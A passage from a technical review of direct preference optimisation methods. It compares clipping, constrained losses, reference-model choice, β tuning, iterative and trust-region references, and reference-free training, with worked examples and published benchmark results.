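Hybrid-DPO's average relative gain over DPO, including the uncorrected AlpacaEval scores, is 41.2%. This average gives heavy weight to low scores. For instance, the rise from 7.9 to 13.9 counts as a 76% gain. In absolute terms, the average gain is 8.9 percentage points.

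Besides clipping, these Hybrid-DPO runs used a SimPO-trained model as the reference and subtracted a further 10 nats from every relative margin in the loss. When the researchers removed both additions from the Llama runs, the lead over DPO on AlpacaEval fell from 8.9 points to 4.7.

In the cleanest comparison, both methods used the same supervised Llama 3 8B model, β and learning rate. Clipping raised the length-corrected score from 24.3 to 28.8 and ranking accuracy on held-out pairs from 55.9% to 60.4%. Hybrid-DPO's answers beat DPO's in 55.9% of direct comparisons. Adding a supervised loss to DPO on the preferred responses helped less, raising the score to 26.1 and ranking accuracy to 56.3%.

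Premature satisfaction is a doubtful explanation for this gain because the comparison used β = 0.01. At that value, a pair with a reference margin of −47 still has a DPO weight of 0.38 when its policy margin reaches zero, so the gradients of such pairs were never close to vanishing. Clipping raises that weight to 0.5, and it raises the weight at the start of training from 0.5 to 0.62. Hybrid-DPO therefore gives these pairs about a quarter to a third more influence. The added weight may also move the model further from the reference, and the comparison does not control for that distance.

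### What clipping does to the optimum

Hybrid-DPO is not equivalent to DPO with a better reference model, because no single distribution can produce its clipped margins. Under any fixed distribution, the margin of B over A is minus the margin of A over B. Suppose the reference margin of A over B is 3. Hybrid-DPO uses 3 when a labeller chooses A, but when a labeller chooses B, it clips the margin from −3 to 0.

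The difference affects the optimum whenever labels conflict. The table shows the policy margin of A over B that minimises each loss at β = 1, with unlimited labels on this one pair.

| Share who prefer A | DPO | Hybrid-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 2.0 | −0.6 |
| 40% | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 73% | 4.0 | 3.6 |

When people have no preference, DPO does not change the reference's odds, whereas Hybrid-DPO halves the margin. If the reference favours A because A is better written in a way the labellers were not judging, Hybrid-DPO discards part of that information. But it ranks the pair correctly when 73% of people prefer B, and DPO does not. For a single pair, Hybrid-DPO's optimum has the right order whenever the majority exceeds two thirds. With a smaller majority, the order can still be wrong, as in the row for 40%.

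Clipping also makes the method more sensitive to wrong labels. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that if the reference ranks a pair correctly and the labeller ranks it wrongly, Hybrid-DPO pushes harder than DPO towards the worse response.

### Does DPO match RLHF only when the optimal policy ranks pairs correctly?

Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim. They argue that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the RLHF optimum gives every preferred response more probability than the rejected one. Since the optimal policy margin is the reference margin plus the reward difference divided by β, this requires

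reference margin > −(reward difference)/β

The running example breaks this condition at β = 10. The reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The RLHF optimum gives A, the worst response, a probability of 0.465 and C, the best, 0.227. The policy margin of C over A is therefore −0.72, although 88% of people prefer C to A.

DPO nevertheless has the same optimum, because the relative margin there is 0.2, which is DPO's target for this pair at β = 10. Substituting the optimal policy into the Bradley-Terry model gives an identity that holds whether the policy margin is positive or negative. Yang and colleagues accept this in an appendix, but maintain that the two objectives differ because the DPO loss always pushes the margin upwards.

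Their proof starts from the RLHF optimum, raises the policy margin on one misranked pair and shows that the DPO loss falls. But it counts only the labels that favour the winner. In the example, raising the relative margin from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.05 on the 88% of labels that favour C, but raises it from 2.13 to 3.05 on the 12% that favour A, so the average rises from 0.37 to 0.41. The proof is therefore another instance of the problem of unanimous labels, which also affects pairs that the optimal policy ranks correctly.

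The remaining criticism applies to the KL-regularised objective that DPO and RLHF share. Its exact optimum can give the worse response more probability than the better one, and RLHF would reach the same policy. Whether this is a fault depends on why the reference favours that response. Lowering β makes such cases rarer.

Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs break their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, but this figure depends on how they measure reward. The reward term, which is the reward difference divided by β, averages only 0.20 nats in their data, which implies an average reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would choose the winner 50.5% of the time at that difference, so the scores are probably not in units of log-odds. Because the reward term is so small, the figure in effect counts pairs with a negative reference margin. If 80% of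 people preferred the winner in each pair, the reward term would be 13.9 nats, and about a third of pairs would break the condition, assuming the reference margins are roughly normally distributed.

They also argue that DPO's gradient is small when the reference margin is very negative, which can leave the policy stuck with the wrong ranking. This is incorrect at the start of training, when every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5. The weight falls only as the policy improves on the reference. When the two responses become equally likely, the weight equals σ(β × reference margin), which at β = 0.1 is 0.27 for a reference margin of −10 but only 0.009 for −47. In the earlier calculation for gradient descent on a single pair, reversing the second margin takes about 40 times as long as reversing the first. Strongly misranked pairs can therefore stay misranked throughout a normal run, although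 they are not stuck permanently.

### Constrained Preference Optimization

To enforce the absolute order, Yang and colleagues add a third term to the KL-regularised objective: a coefficient γ times the average policy margin on the training pairs. Their derivation leads to a loss called Constrained Preference Optimization:

−log σ(β × relative margin − γ[1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)])

The subtracted term keeps the gradient weight high until the relative margin is large enough to offset it. The reference's probabilities in the brackets replace the optimal policy's probabilities, which appear in the exact derivation.

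The formula does not work for whole responses if taken literally. If a response has a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and γ is 0.25, the value used in the experiments, the subtracted term exceeds 10³⁹. Every pair would then keep a weight of 1 throughout training. This would be much like the unweighted method, which made models degenerate in Rafailov and colleagues' tests. A practical version has to rescale the probabilities, for example by averaging log-probabilities over tokens.

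The table gives the main results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length, and the ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 20.4 | 26.9 (25.3–28.5) |
| DPO | 25.1 | 28.9 (27.2–30.4) |
| SimPO | 25.9 | 30.0 (27.3–32.3) |
| Constrained Preference Optimization | 26.6 | 32.6 (30.7–35.0) |

The new method's lead over DPO is small on AlpacaEval 2 and clearer on Arena-Hard, but it was much larger when the researchers deliberately damaged the reference. They fine-tuned the model on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then used the result as both the starting point and the reference for training on the remaining pairs. DPO scored between 15.5 and 17.2 on AlpacaEval 2, and the new method scored between 24.3 and 27.6. DPO left many pairs with a policy margin above the reference's but still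 below zero, while the new method raised most of these margins above zero.

This test shows that moving away from a bad reference helps, but it doesn't establish that judging response pairs in absolute terms helps. A smaller β would also let DPO move further from the reference, so a fair comparison would retune β for each damaged reference.

Yang and colleagues derive a second loss from a hard constraint that requires every policy margin to be at least some threshold. They don't test this loss, which is the smoothed form of Hybrid-DPO with that threshold in place of zero. Their additional experiments do test clipping at zero, which did poorly. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, clipping scored 23.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and Constrained Preference Optimization scored 34.0. The comparison omits ordinary DPO, so it does not directly contradict the gain that Yuan and colleagues found. But clipping and Constrained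 Preference Optimization are both meant to correct misranked pairs, so the gap between them makes it harder to attribute both sets of results to that correction.

### Why a good response can have a low probability

The argument for judging a pair in absolute terms is that the model generates text from its own probabilities, without the reference. For this reason, Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than implicit-reward accuracy. *SimPO* (2024) starts from the same mismatch between a reward measured against the reference and generation without it. But the probability of one exact string is a poor guide to how often a model gives that kind of answer.

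Suppose a prompt has one bad answer, "I don't know", and 1,000 equally good answers that differ only in wording. The model gives the bad answer 10% of the time and splits the other 90% equally among the good ones. Each good answer has a probability of 0.0009, so its policy margin over the bad one is −4.7. Ranking accuracy is therefore zero, even though the model answers well 90% of the time. Conversely, if one good answer has a probability of 0.01 and 1,000 bad wordings share the rest equally, ranking accuracy is 100% even though the model answers badly 99% of the time.

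The relative margin removes the effect of the number of wordings. Suppose the reference gave "I don't know" half the time and split the other half evenly among the 1,000 good answers. The reference's margin for a good answer over the bad one was then −6.9, so the relative margin is 2.2, or log 9. This is the log of the ninefold improvement in the odds of a good answer, from 1:1 to 9:1.

Length has a similar effect. If each token lowers a response's log-probability by an average of 1 nat, 50 extra tokens lower it by 50 nats, about one standard deviation of the reference margins that Yang and colleagues measured. Most of this difference cancels in the relative margin if the trained model and the reference find the extra tokens about equally predictable, but it does not cancel in the policy margin. Chen and colleagues report that the four tuned models rank only 40–42% of pairs correctly with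 summed log-probabilities, which is worse than chance, but 53–54% with averages. Preferred responses tend to be longer, so length explains part of the apparent failure. Averaging does not fully solve this, because nobody knows how to sample from length-averaged probabilities.

According to Wills and colleagues, the DPO loss targets contextual preference accuracy, their term for the rate at which labels agree with the sign of the relative margin, with half credit when the margin is zero. An untrained copy of the reference therefore scores 50%. The highest possible score is the average size of the majority, so if 88% of people prefer C to A, no model can score above 88% on that pair.

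They prove that any predictor that minimises the population loss also maximises this accuracy. If the loss exceeds its minimum by e, the accuracy is at most √(2e) below its maximum. An excess loss of 0.01 can therefore lower the accuracy by at most 14 percentage points, and an excess of 0.0001 by at most 1.4. The excess includes any loss that remains because no reward fits the preferences.

On this measure, a pair with a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1 counts as a success. But Wills and colleagues do not present the measure as a test of generated text, because a high score can occur alongside likelihood displacement. Judging pairs by their absolute order has the same limitation.

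### Does absolute order improve generated text?

Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with the quality of generated text in two experiments on Pythia 2.8B. They measured quality as a win rate, with GPT-4 judging 500 responses to training prompts. During a single pass of DPO training, ranking accuracy and win rate first rose together. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test pairs was still improving.

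The second experiment multiplied the reference margin in the DPO loss by a number between 0 and 2. At 0 the loss depends only on the policy margin, and at 1 it is ordinary DPO. Ranking accuracy and text quality again rose together only while the model stayed near the reference, which happened when the multiplier was large. A model can therefore rank more pairs correctly and still write worse text. But distance from the reference changed along with ranking accuracy in both experiments, so neither shows how better ranking would affect the text at a fixed distance.

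A convincing test would tune both DPO and a method that targets absolute order, then compare them with the same reference and the same KL(π‖π_ref), measured on the models' own responses. It would need several random seeds and judgements of fresh answers of similar length. A control run could give the same extra weight to randomly chosen pairs, to separate the benefit of correcting misranked pairs from the effect of the extra weight itself. If absolute order matters, the method that targets it should produce better answers than both DPO and the control, and its advantage should remain when the two responses in each training pair are equally long. The Hybrid-DPO test that changed only the clipping comes closest, but it did not match the models' distance from the reference or include such a control.

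## Which model should be the reference, and how strong should the penalty be?

Most DPO runs use the starting model as the reference and treat β, the strength of the penalty, as a setting to tune. The best β is usually small enough to let the model move a long way from the reference, but setting it slightly too low can ruin the model. Some engineers choose a different reference or update it during training. Both changes can improve results, partly because they weaken the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

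### How small β can be

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, varied β while using the starting model as the reference. They trained supervised versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral 7B and Tulu 2, for up to three passes through UltraFeedback and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores and, on held-out pairs, implicit-reward and ranking accuracy, all in per cent.

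| β | Mistral: score | Implicit reward | Ranking | Tulu 2: score | Implicit reward | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 50.0 | 43.5 | 8.50 | 50.0 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 71.8 | 49.5 | 9.38 | 77.3 | 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 74.4 | 51.3 | 9.96 | 77.8 | 48.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 74.6 | 54.4 | 10.46 | 76.6 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 75.1 | 60.5 | 7.86 | 75.8 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 76.6 | 70.4 | degenerate | 75.0 | 68.0 |

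Earlier DPO versions of Mistral and Tulu 2 had used β = 0.1. Lowering β to 0.01 raised Mistral's score by 2.2 points, but halving it to 0.005 then lowered the score by 3.9 points. Tulu 2 did best at 0.02 and no longer produced usable text by 0.005. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model also did best at 0.02, though its scores varied by only about a point until it broke down at 0.001.

Neither accuracy measure would have identified the best β. Implicit-reward accuracy hardly changes over the range, and ranking accuracy keeps rising after the answers have got worse. The broken Tulu 2 model still ranks 68% of pairs correctly.

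Some of the damage is visible in individual tokens. As β fell, a growing minority of tokens had probabilities very different from the reference model's. The token that ends a response lost the most probability, so answers became longer. At β = 0.01, Mistral's answers were about 75% longer than before training. Liu and colleagues point out that a penalty on whole responses does not prevent extreme changes in the probabilities of single tokens.

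Later researchers have settled on similar values. For example, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) uses β = 0.01 for both Mistral and Llama 3 8B. But as Kruzhilov's experiments showed, the effect of β depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so a value that works in one training setup may be wrong for another.

### A reference that differs from the starting model

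If the reference is not a copy of the starting model, the relative margins are no longer zero at the start, so the gradient weights differ between pairs from the first step. Suppose the reference's margin on a pair is 20 nats higher than the starting model's. The pair then starts with a weight of 0.55 at β = 0.01 and almost exactly 1 at β = 1. If the reference's margin is 20 nats lower, the weights are 0.45 and about two billionths. At a large β, training gives almost no weight to pairs on which the model already has a bigger margin than the reference, and nearly full weight to the others until the model's margin approaches the reference's.

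The optimum also changes, to the new reference adjusted towards responses with higher rewards. A large β now makes the model imitate that reference, at least on the training pairs, instead of keeping the model as it was.

Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models as references. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 scored 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 34.40. The table gives the trained models' best scores, with the corresponding β in brackets.

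| Trained model | Itself as reference | Mistral Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.25 (0.01) | 20.25 (1) | 15.37 (0.01) |
| Tulu 2 7B | 10.46 (0.02) | 7.85 (1) | 11.17 (1) |

Mistral gained four points from a reference in its own family, but using the much stronger Llama 3 as the reference gave a worse result than using Mistral's own starting model. Tulu 2, which is based on Llama 2, did best with Llama 3 as the reference. It ended below its pre-DPO score of 8.50 with Mistral Instruct. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only when it is compatible with the trained model, probably through a similar architecture or similar pretraining data. The two models do not need the same tokeniser, because DPO uses the probability of each whole response, and Tulu 2 and Llama 3 use different ones.

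Four combinations are weak evidence for a rule about compatibility, and Tulu 2's gain of 0.7 points is small for a test with 804 prompts. Mistral's gain is clearer, but the trained model only matched its reference, at a large β. This looks more like imitation of a better model than better use of the preference labels. Imitation would also explain why compatibility matters, because the margins of two unrelated models can differ due to style or length, and at a large β these differences determine which pairs have little effect on training.

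### Pre-DPO

A reference trained from the same starting model should avoid the compatibility problem. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) first trains a model with standard DPO or SimPO. It then trains the original starting model with DPO on the same data, using the model from the first run as a "guiding" reference.

At the start of the second run, a pair's weight depends on how far the first run moved its margin. At β = 0.05, a pair whose margin rose by 22 nats starts with a weight of 0.75, and one whose margin fell by 22 nats starts with 0.25. Pairs that the model can learn easily therefore count for more than pairs that conflict with the rest of the data. Giving the conflicting pairs less weight helps if their labels are wrong, but not if the labels are correct and the pairs are just difficult.

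The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores. Pan and colleagues tuned β and the learning rate separately for each method, and the last two columns show the best β for DPO and for Pre-DPO with a DPO-trained guide.

| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO, DPO guide | SimPO | Pre-DPO, SimPO guide | β, DPO | β, Pre-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, supervised | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
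| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The second run improved all eight AlpacaEval scores, by 2.5 points on average, and seven of the eight Arena-Hard scores. It also doubled the training, so Pan and colleagues ran ordinary DPO for two passes as a control. The two Llama models scored 11.0 and 35.2 in the control, lower than with Pre-DPO.

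Their other evidence is weaker. After training, Pre-DPO had a higher average gradient weight than DPO, which they interpret as better use of the data, but a reference with larger margins raises the weights by construction. They also split UltraFeedback into halves and trained a guide on each. On one half, DPO scored 11.6, while Pre-DPO scored 13.9 with the guide from the same half and 12.9 with the other guide. On the other half, the corresponding scores were 13.9, 14.1 and 13.8, so Pre-DPO made almost no difference there.

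Liu and colleagues had tried the same procedure on Mistral in 2024. With a DPO-trained reference that scored 16.24, the new model scored 16.75 at β = 1 but did worse than the reference at the other four values of β. Yuan and colleagues found that a SimPO-trained reference also doesn't put every pair in the right order.

### What repeated rounds do to the penalty

Engineers can also run DPO repeatedly, with the model from each round as both the starting point and the reference for the next. Suppose every round has the same β and the same reward, and reaches its exact optimum. The first round gives

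π₁(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z₁

and the second, which has π₁ as its reference, gives

π₂(y) = π₁(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z₂ = π_ref(y) exp(2r(y)/β) / (Z₁Z₂)

Every further round adds another r(y)/β to the exponent, so after K rounds

π_K(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(K r(y)/β)

This is the optimum of a single KL-regularised objective with the original reference and a penalty strength of β/K. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.01.

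In the running example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, two rounds at β = 1 give the policy (0.037, 0.163, 0.801), the same as one round at β = 0.5. This policy has a KL divergence of 0.92 nats from the original reference, but the second round penalises only its divergence from the first round's policy, which is 0.18 nats. After ten rounds, C has more than 99.9% of the probability.

If β differs between rounds, the reciprocal of the combined β is the sum of the rounds' reciprocals. This also applies to Pre-DPO with a DPO-trained guide, because the exact optimum depends on the reference and not on where training starts. For the supervised Llama model, a first run at β = 0.005 and a second at 0.05 give a combined β of 1/(200 + 20), or about 0.0045. This is so close to 0.005 that the gain in score probably comes from the training path or from chance. For Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the combined β is 0.025.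 Pan and colleagues tested DPO at 0.01 and 0.05 but nothing in between, so a finer search might have produced some of the same gain.

When each round uses different preferences, the rewards add up instead. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trains Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on one preference objective after another, using the model from the previous round as the reference. In evaluation, it measures every margin against the original model because margins against a changing reference would not be comparable.

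### Trust Region DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference during a single run. A hard update copies the current policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update happens after every step and sets the reference's weights to

α × (policy's weights) + (1 − α) × (reference's old weights)

They call the results Trust Region methods, after optimisation algorithms that search only a limited region around the current point before moving it.

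The table shows their results, in per cent, for Llama 3 8B with α = 0.8 and τ = 32. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length.

| Model and benchmark | DPO, fixed | Soft | Hard | IPO, fixed | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| Base, Arena-Hard | 15.9 | 21.3 | 20.2 | 17.8 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
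| Instruct, Arena-Hard | 32.6 | 34.7 | 32.4 | 30.5 | 33.8 | 34.5 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues copied the SimPO paper's set-up and took the fixed-reference scores from that paper instead of rerunning those models. Part of the nine-point gain might therefore come from differences in how the two groups trained or evaluated their models. Results with Pythia models of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters were mixed. On dialogue and summarisation, DPO with an updated reference won more often than it lost in eight of 12 comparisons with ordinary DPO.

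Frequent updates remove most of the original penalty. If the policy moves steadily, a soft update with α = 0.8 keeps the reference only a quarter of a step behind it. The relative margins stay near zero, so every pair keeps a weight close to 0.5. Pan and colleagues also note that frequent updates make the weights more uniform and may weaken the reference's restraining effect.

In this limit the loss no longer has a target margin. β then only scales the gradient, and an optimiser such as Adam largely cancels that effect because it rescales its steps by the gradient's size. The learning rate and the number of steps therefore decide how far the model moves. Rafailov and colleagues found that weighting every example equally could make a model degenerate, so these settings probably work only because the runs are short enough.

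Updating the reference also removes IPO's main advantage, its finite target. After each hard update, the target moves another 1/(2β) away from the original model. A run of 480 steps with an update every τ = 32 steps has 15 stages. If each stage reached its target at β = 0.1, the margin on a pair with a unanimous label would grow to 75 nats, compared with 5 under a fixed reference.

### Does updating the reference reduce overoptimisation?

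Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that it does, because the DPO loss flattens as the relative margin grows. If training has started to lower the probability of the preferred responses, later gradients may be too weak to reverse the fall. Resetting the reference brings the relative margin back to zero and makes the loss steep again.

The formula for repeated rounds suggests the opposite. If the learned reward overestimates a response by 0.1, one exact round at β = 0.1 multiplies that response's odds by 2.7, and ten rounds multiply them by 22,000. Repeated exact rounds also produce the same policy as a single run with a smaller β, so they can't improve quality at a given distance from the original model. Any such improvement must come from runs that stop short of the optimum.

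Testing this requires comparing the two kinds of method at the same distance from the original model. Gorbatovski and colleagues did so with Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data, training at several values of β. GPT-4 rated answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. Close to the original model, models trained with fixed and updated references received similar ratings. Further away, ratings declined sooner for models with a fixed reference and reached a higher peak for those with an updated reference. The same was true of IPO.

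They also trained on a small artificial problem with 100 random seeds. With a fixed reference, DPO and IPO moved probability to responses outside the data. With an updated reference, the responses outside the data lost probability and the preferred ones gained it.

These results support only the claim that, in a finite run, updating the reference can let a model move further from its starting point before quality falls. The models got their best ratings at larger divergences from the original, so updating did not keep them closer to it. The evidence on real text comes from one small model. The researchers also chose α and τ partly because those settings had already beaten DPO on the same ratings, so the comparison favours the updated methods.

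### Pairs from the current model or from other models

The choice of reference is separate from the choice of training pairs. Pairs can come from the model being trained (on-policy) or from other models or people (off-policy), and many datasets fall in between. For their Instruct models, Pan and colleagues sampled six answers per prompt from the starting model and paired the ones a reward model ranked best and worst. Those pairs were on-policy at the start of training but became less so as the model changed.

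DPO's derivation allows preference pairs to come from a fixed dataset or from the policy being trained, but with on-policy pairs, labellers see the mistakes the model actually makes. If a bad kind of response becomes more likely, it appears in later pairs and labellers reject it, which addresses the coverage problem of a fixed dataset. Sampling from the policy also makes the loss more like a true KL penalty.

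*Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral AI's technical report on a family of small models, describes an online version of DPO. For each prompt, the current policy writes two answers and a separate reward model estimates the probability that each is better. An answer that gets stuck in an endless loop automatically loses. Mistral reports that this method matched human preferences significantly better than DPO on a fixed dataset. The method also brings back the reward model and the sampling that DPO was designed to avoid.

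Mistral trains on the estimated probabilities instead of declaring one answer the winner, which keeps the target margin finite. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach for a model that also handles images. At β = 0.1, an estimate of 55% sets a target margin of 2 nats, and an estimate of 95% sets one of 29 nats. Mistral also adjusts the reward model's temperature, which makes all its estimates more or less confident. Halving the log-odds this way has the same effect on the optimum as doubling β, so the temperature acts as a second control on the penalty.

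Off-policy pairs can show a model better answers than it would write itself. The Allen Institute for AI used such pairs to train its open Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that many of the preferred answers came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. The institute calls this delta learning because it relies on the difference between the answers. Olmo 3 got worse with further supervised training on the larger Qwen model's reasoning, but improved when trained to prefer that reasoning to the smaller model's.

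The table gives the average benchmark score of a 7-billion-parameter development model after DPO on different data.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous model, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer generators and a newer GPT judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
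| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Qwen pairs and GPT-judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Making the rejected answers worse helped, but replacing the generators with better ones did not, probably because both answers in a pair were then good. On-policy pairs may have the same problem, since two answers from the same model are often close in quality.

A weakness of using pairs from two fixed models is that the larger model's answer is always preferred, so the trained model can lower the loss by learning any feature that distinguishes the two models' answers, such as length. In a fifth of the Qwen pairs, the preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For its chat data, the laboratory therefore kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some scores after DPO, but the 7-billion-parameter model ended up better after reinforcement learning.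 *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studies such biases by rebuilding the preference data for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with only two generators.

### What recent open models do

Recent open models usually start DPO from a supervised checkpoint, and a copy of that checkpoint is still a common reference. For example, *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains the supervised OLMo 2 7B model on its official preference data, with the initial model as the reference. Mistral's reasoning models are an exception, because they go through reinforcement learning before online DPO.

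The OLMo recipe divides each response's log-ratio by its length, and the OLMo 2 run uses β = 5. With summed log-probabilities, this is equivalent to β = 0.01 for two responses of 500 tokens and β = 0.1 for two responses of 50 tokens. The penalty on typical answers is thus in the range that Liu and colleagues explored, though it is weaker for long answers than for short ones.

*GroupDPO* (2026) shows how much β can matter on this larger scale. It trains the supervised Olmo 3 7B model with a variant of DPO that compares eight responses at a time. At β = 2, the average mathematics score was 38.2 after 200 steps but had fallen to zero by step 1,139. Adding a supervised loss prevented the collapse, though the score still fell from 50.6 at an earlier checkpoint to 46.5 at the end. At β = 10 with the same loss, it fell only from 51.2 to 50.4.

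Developers also limit the distance from the reference by controlling how much they train. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI made a single pass through the data and tuned the learning rate and the number of pairs. Scores on AlpacaEval and a logic benchmark stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on competition mathematics were still rising, so no stopping point suited every task. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another open model, describes a different way to choose an endpoint, in which the developers saved 16 checkpoints while training with a DPO variant that also uses a reference and tested ways of merging them.

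Olmo 3 is trained without a KL penalty in the reinforcement learning stage that follows DPO. According to *Olmo 3*, removing the penalty allowed larger changes to the policy without causing overoptimisation or unstable training.

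## What restrains the model when the reference is removed?

Reference-free methods train on preference pairs without keeping a reference model in memory. In theory, removing the reference turns the KL penalty into a reward for randomness, which does little to keep a language model close to its starting point. In practice, these methods still work because they start from a good model and change it only slightly, sometimes with help from a supervised loss or length normalisation. When researchers tune every method with similar care, the best reference-free methods do about as well as DPO.

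### From a KL penalty to an entropy bonus

If the reference gives two responses the same probability, the reference margin is zero. Deleting π_ref from the DPO loss is therefore the same as using a uniform reference, one that gives every response equal probability. The loss becomes

−log σ(β × policy margin)

Suppose a prompt has N possible responses, so each has probability 1/N under the uniform reference. Then

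KL(π‖uniform) = Σ π(y) log[N π(y)] = log N − H(π)

where H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y) is the policy's entropy, which is higher the more evenly the policy spreads its probability. Because log N is a constant, the KL-regularised objective turns into

expected reward + β H(π)

Liu and colleagues proved that DPO without a reference is equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning by repeating DPO's derivation with the reference removed. The optimal policy is exp(r(y)/β)/Z, so the reward equals β log π(y) + β log Z, and Z cancels when two responses are compared, as in DPO. The result describes the optimum and needs the same assumptions as DPO's derivation.

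A larger β now pulls the policy towards the uniform distribution instead of towards the starting model. The table compares the two optima in the running example, where A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the starting model and rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| β | Optimum with the reference | Optimum without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) |
| 10 | (0.465, 0.308, 0.227) | (0.301, 0.332, 0.367) |
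| very large | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) |

The difference is small with three sensible responses, but nearly all of the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens are gibberish. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ of them were good, the optimal policy would produce a good one half the time only if good responses scored 852β higher in reward than the rest. At β = 0.1 that is a gap of 85, whereas people choose the better response 99.3% of the time when the gap is only 5. The entropy bonus also favours length, because there are far more long strings than short ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 99.998% of all strings of up to 100 tokens have exactly 100.

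A reference model rules out gibberish by giving it almost no probability. Without a reference model, the exact optimum of the training objective would usually be useless, so reference-free training can work only if it stops far from that optimum.

### The same loss with and without a reference

Liu and colleagues tested this loss in 2024 on the Mistral 7B model from their β sweep, again choosing the best β for each method. They also tried using the supervised model's probability of the response without the prompt as the reference. The scores are length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 results.

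| Training | Best β | Score (%) | Ranking accuracy (%) | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | – | 7.57 | 43.5 | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5 | 359 |
| No reference | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7 | 745 |
| Reference that ignores the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2 | 389 |

Removing the reference lowered the score by 3.4 points and doubled the length of the answers, even though the model ranked more pairs correctly. Much of the extra length comes from the probabilities the model gave to the token that ends a response. Reference-free training made these probabilities more extreme than DPO did, but they differed less between preferred and rejected responses. Even a reference that did not depend on the prompt prevented most of the lengthening, probably because any language model gives long strings low probability.

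Liu and colleagues suggest that the best β was so large because higher entropy helps to prevent degeneration. A large β may also help because, under this loss, it effectively stops training early on each pair. At β = 100, a pair with a policy margin of only 0.1 nats has a gradient weight of 0.00005, so pairs have almost no further effect on training once their responses are in the right order.

### An entropy bonus in reinforcement learning

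If entropy did restrain a model, it should also do so in reinforcement learning, where the model constantly produces new responses. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) used either a KL penalty or an entropy bonus when training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They divided the bonus by response length so that the model could not increase it just by writing more.

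Training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with a KL penalty, but models of all three sizes soon overoptimised at that rate with an entropy bonus instead. Lowering the rate to 10⁻⁷ stabilised the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, though the 1-billion-parameter model did equally well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model ended no better than its supervised starting point with any bonus tested, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸.

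In well-tuned runs with the KL penalty, KL(π‖π_ref) rose at first and then grew slowly. With the entropy bonus, it kept growing roughly in proportion to training time in the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models. The KL penalty on a response increases as the model makes it more likely than the reference does, which pushes the model back towards the reference. The entropy bonus increases whenever a sampled response becomes less likely, regardless of how likely it was under the starting model, so it doesn't push the model back.

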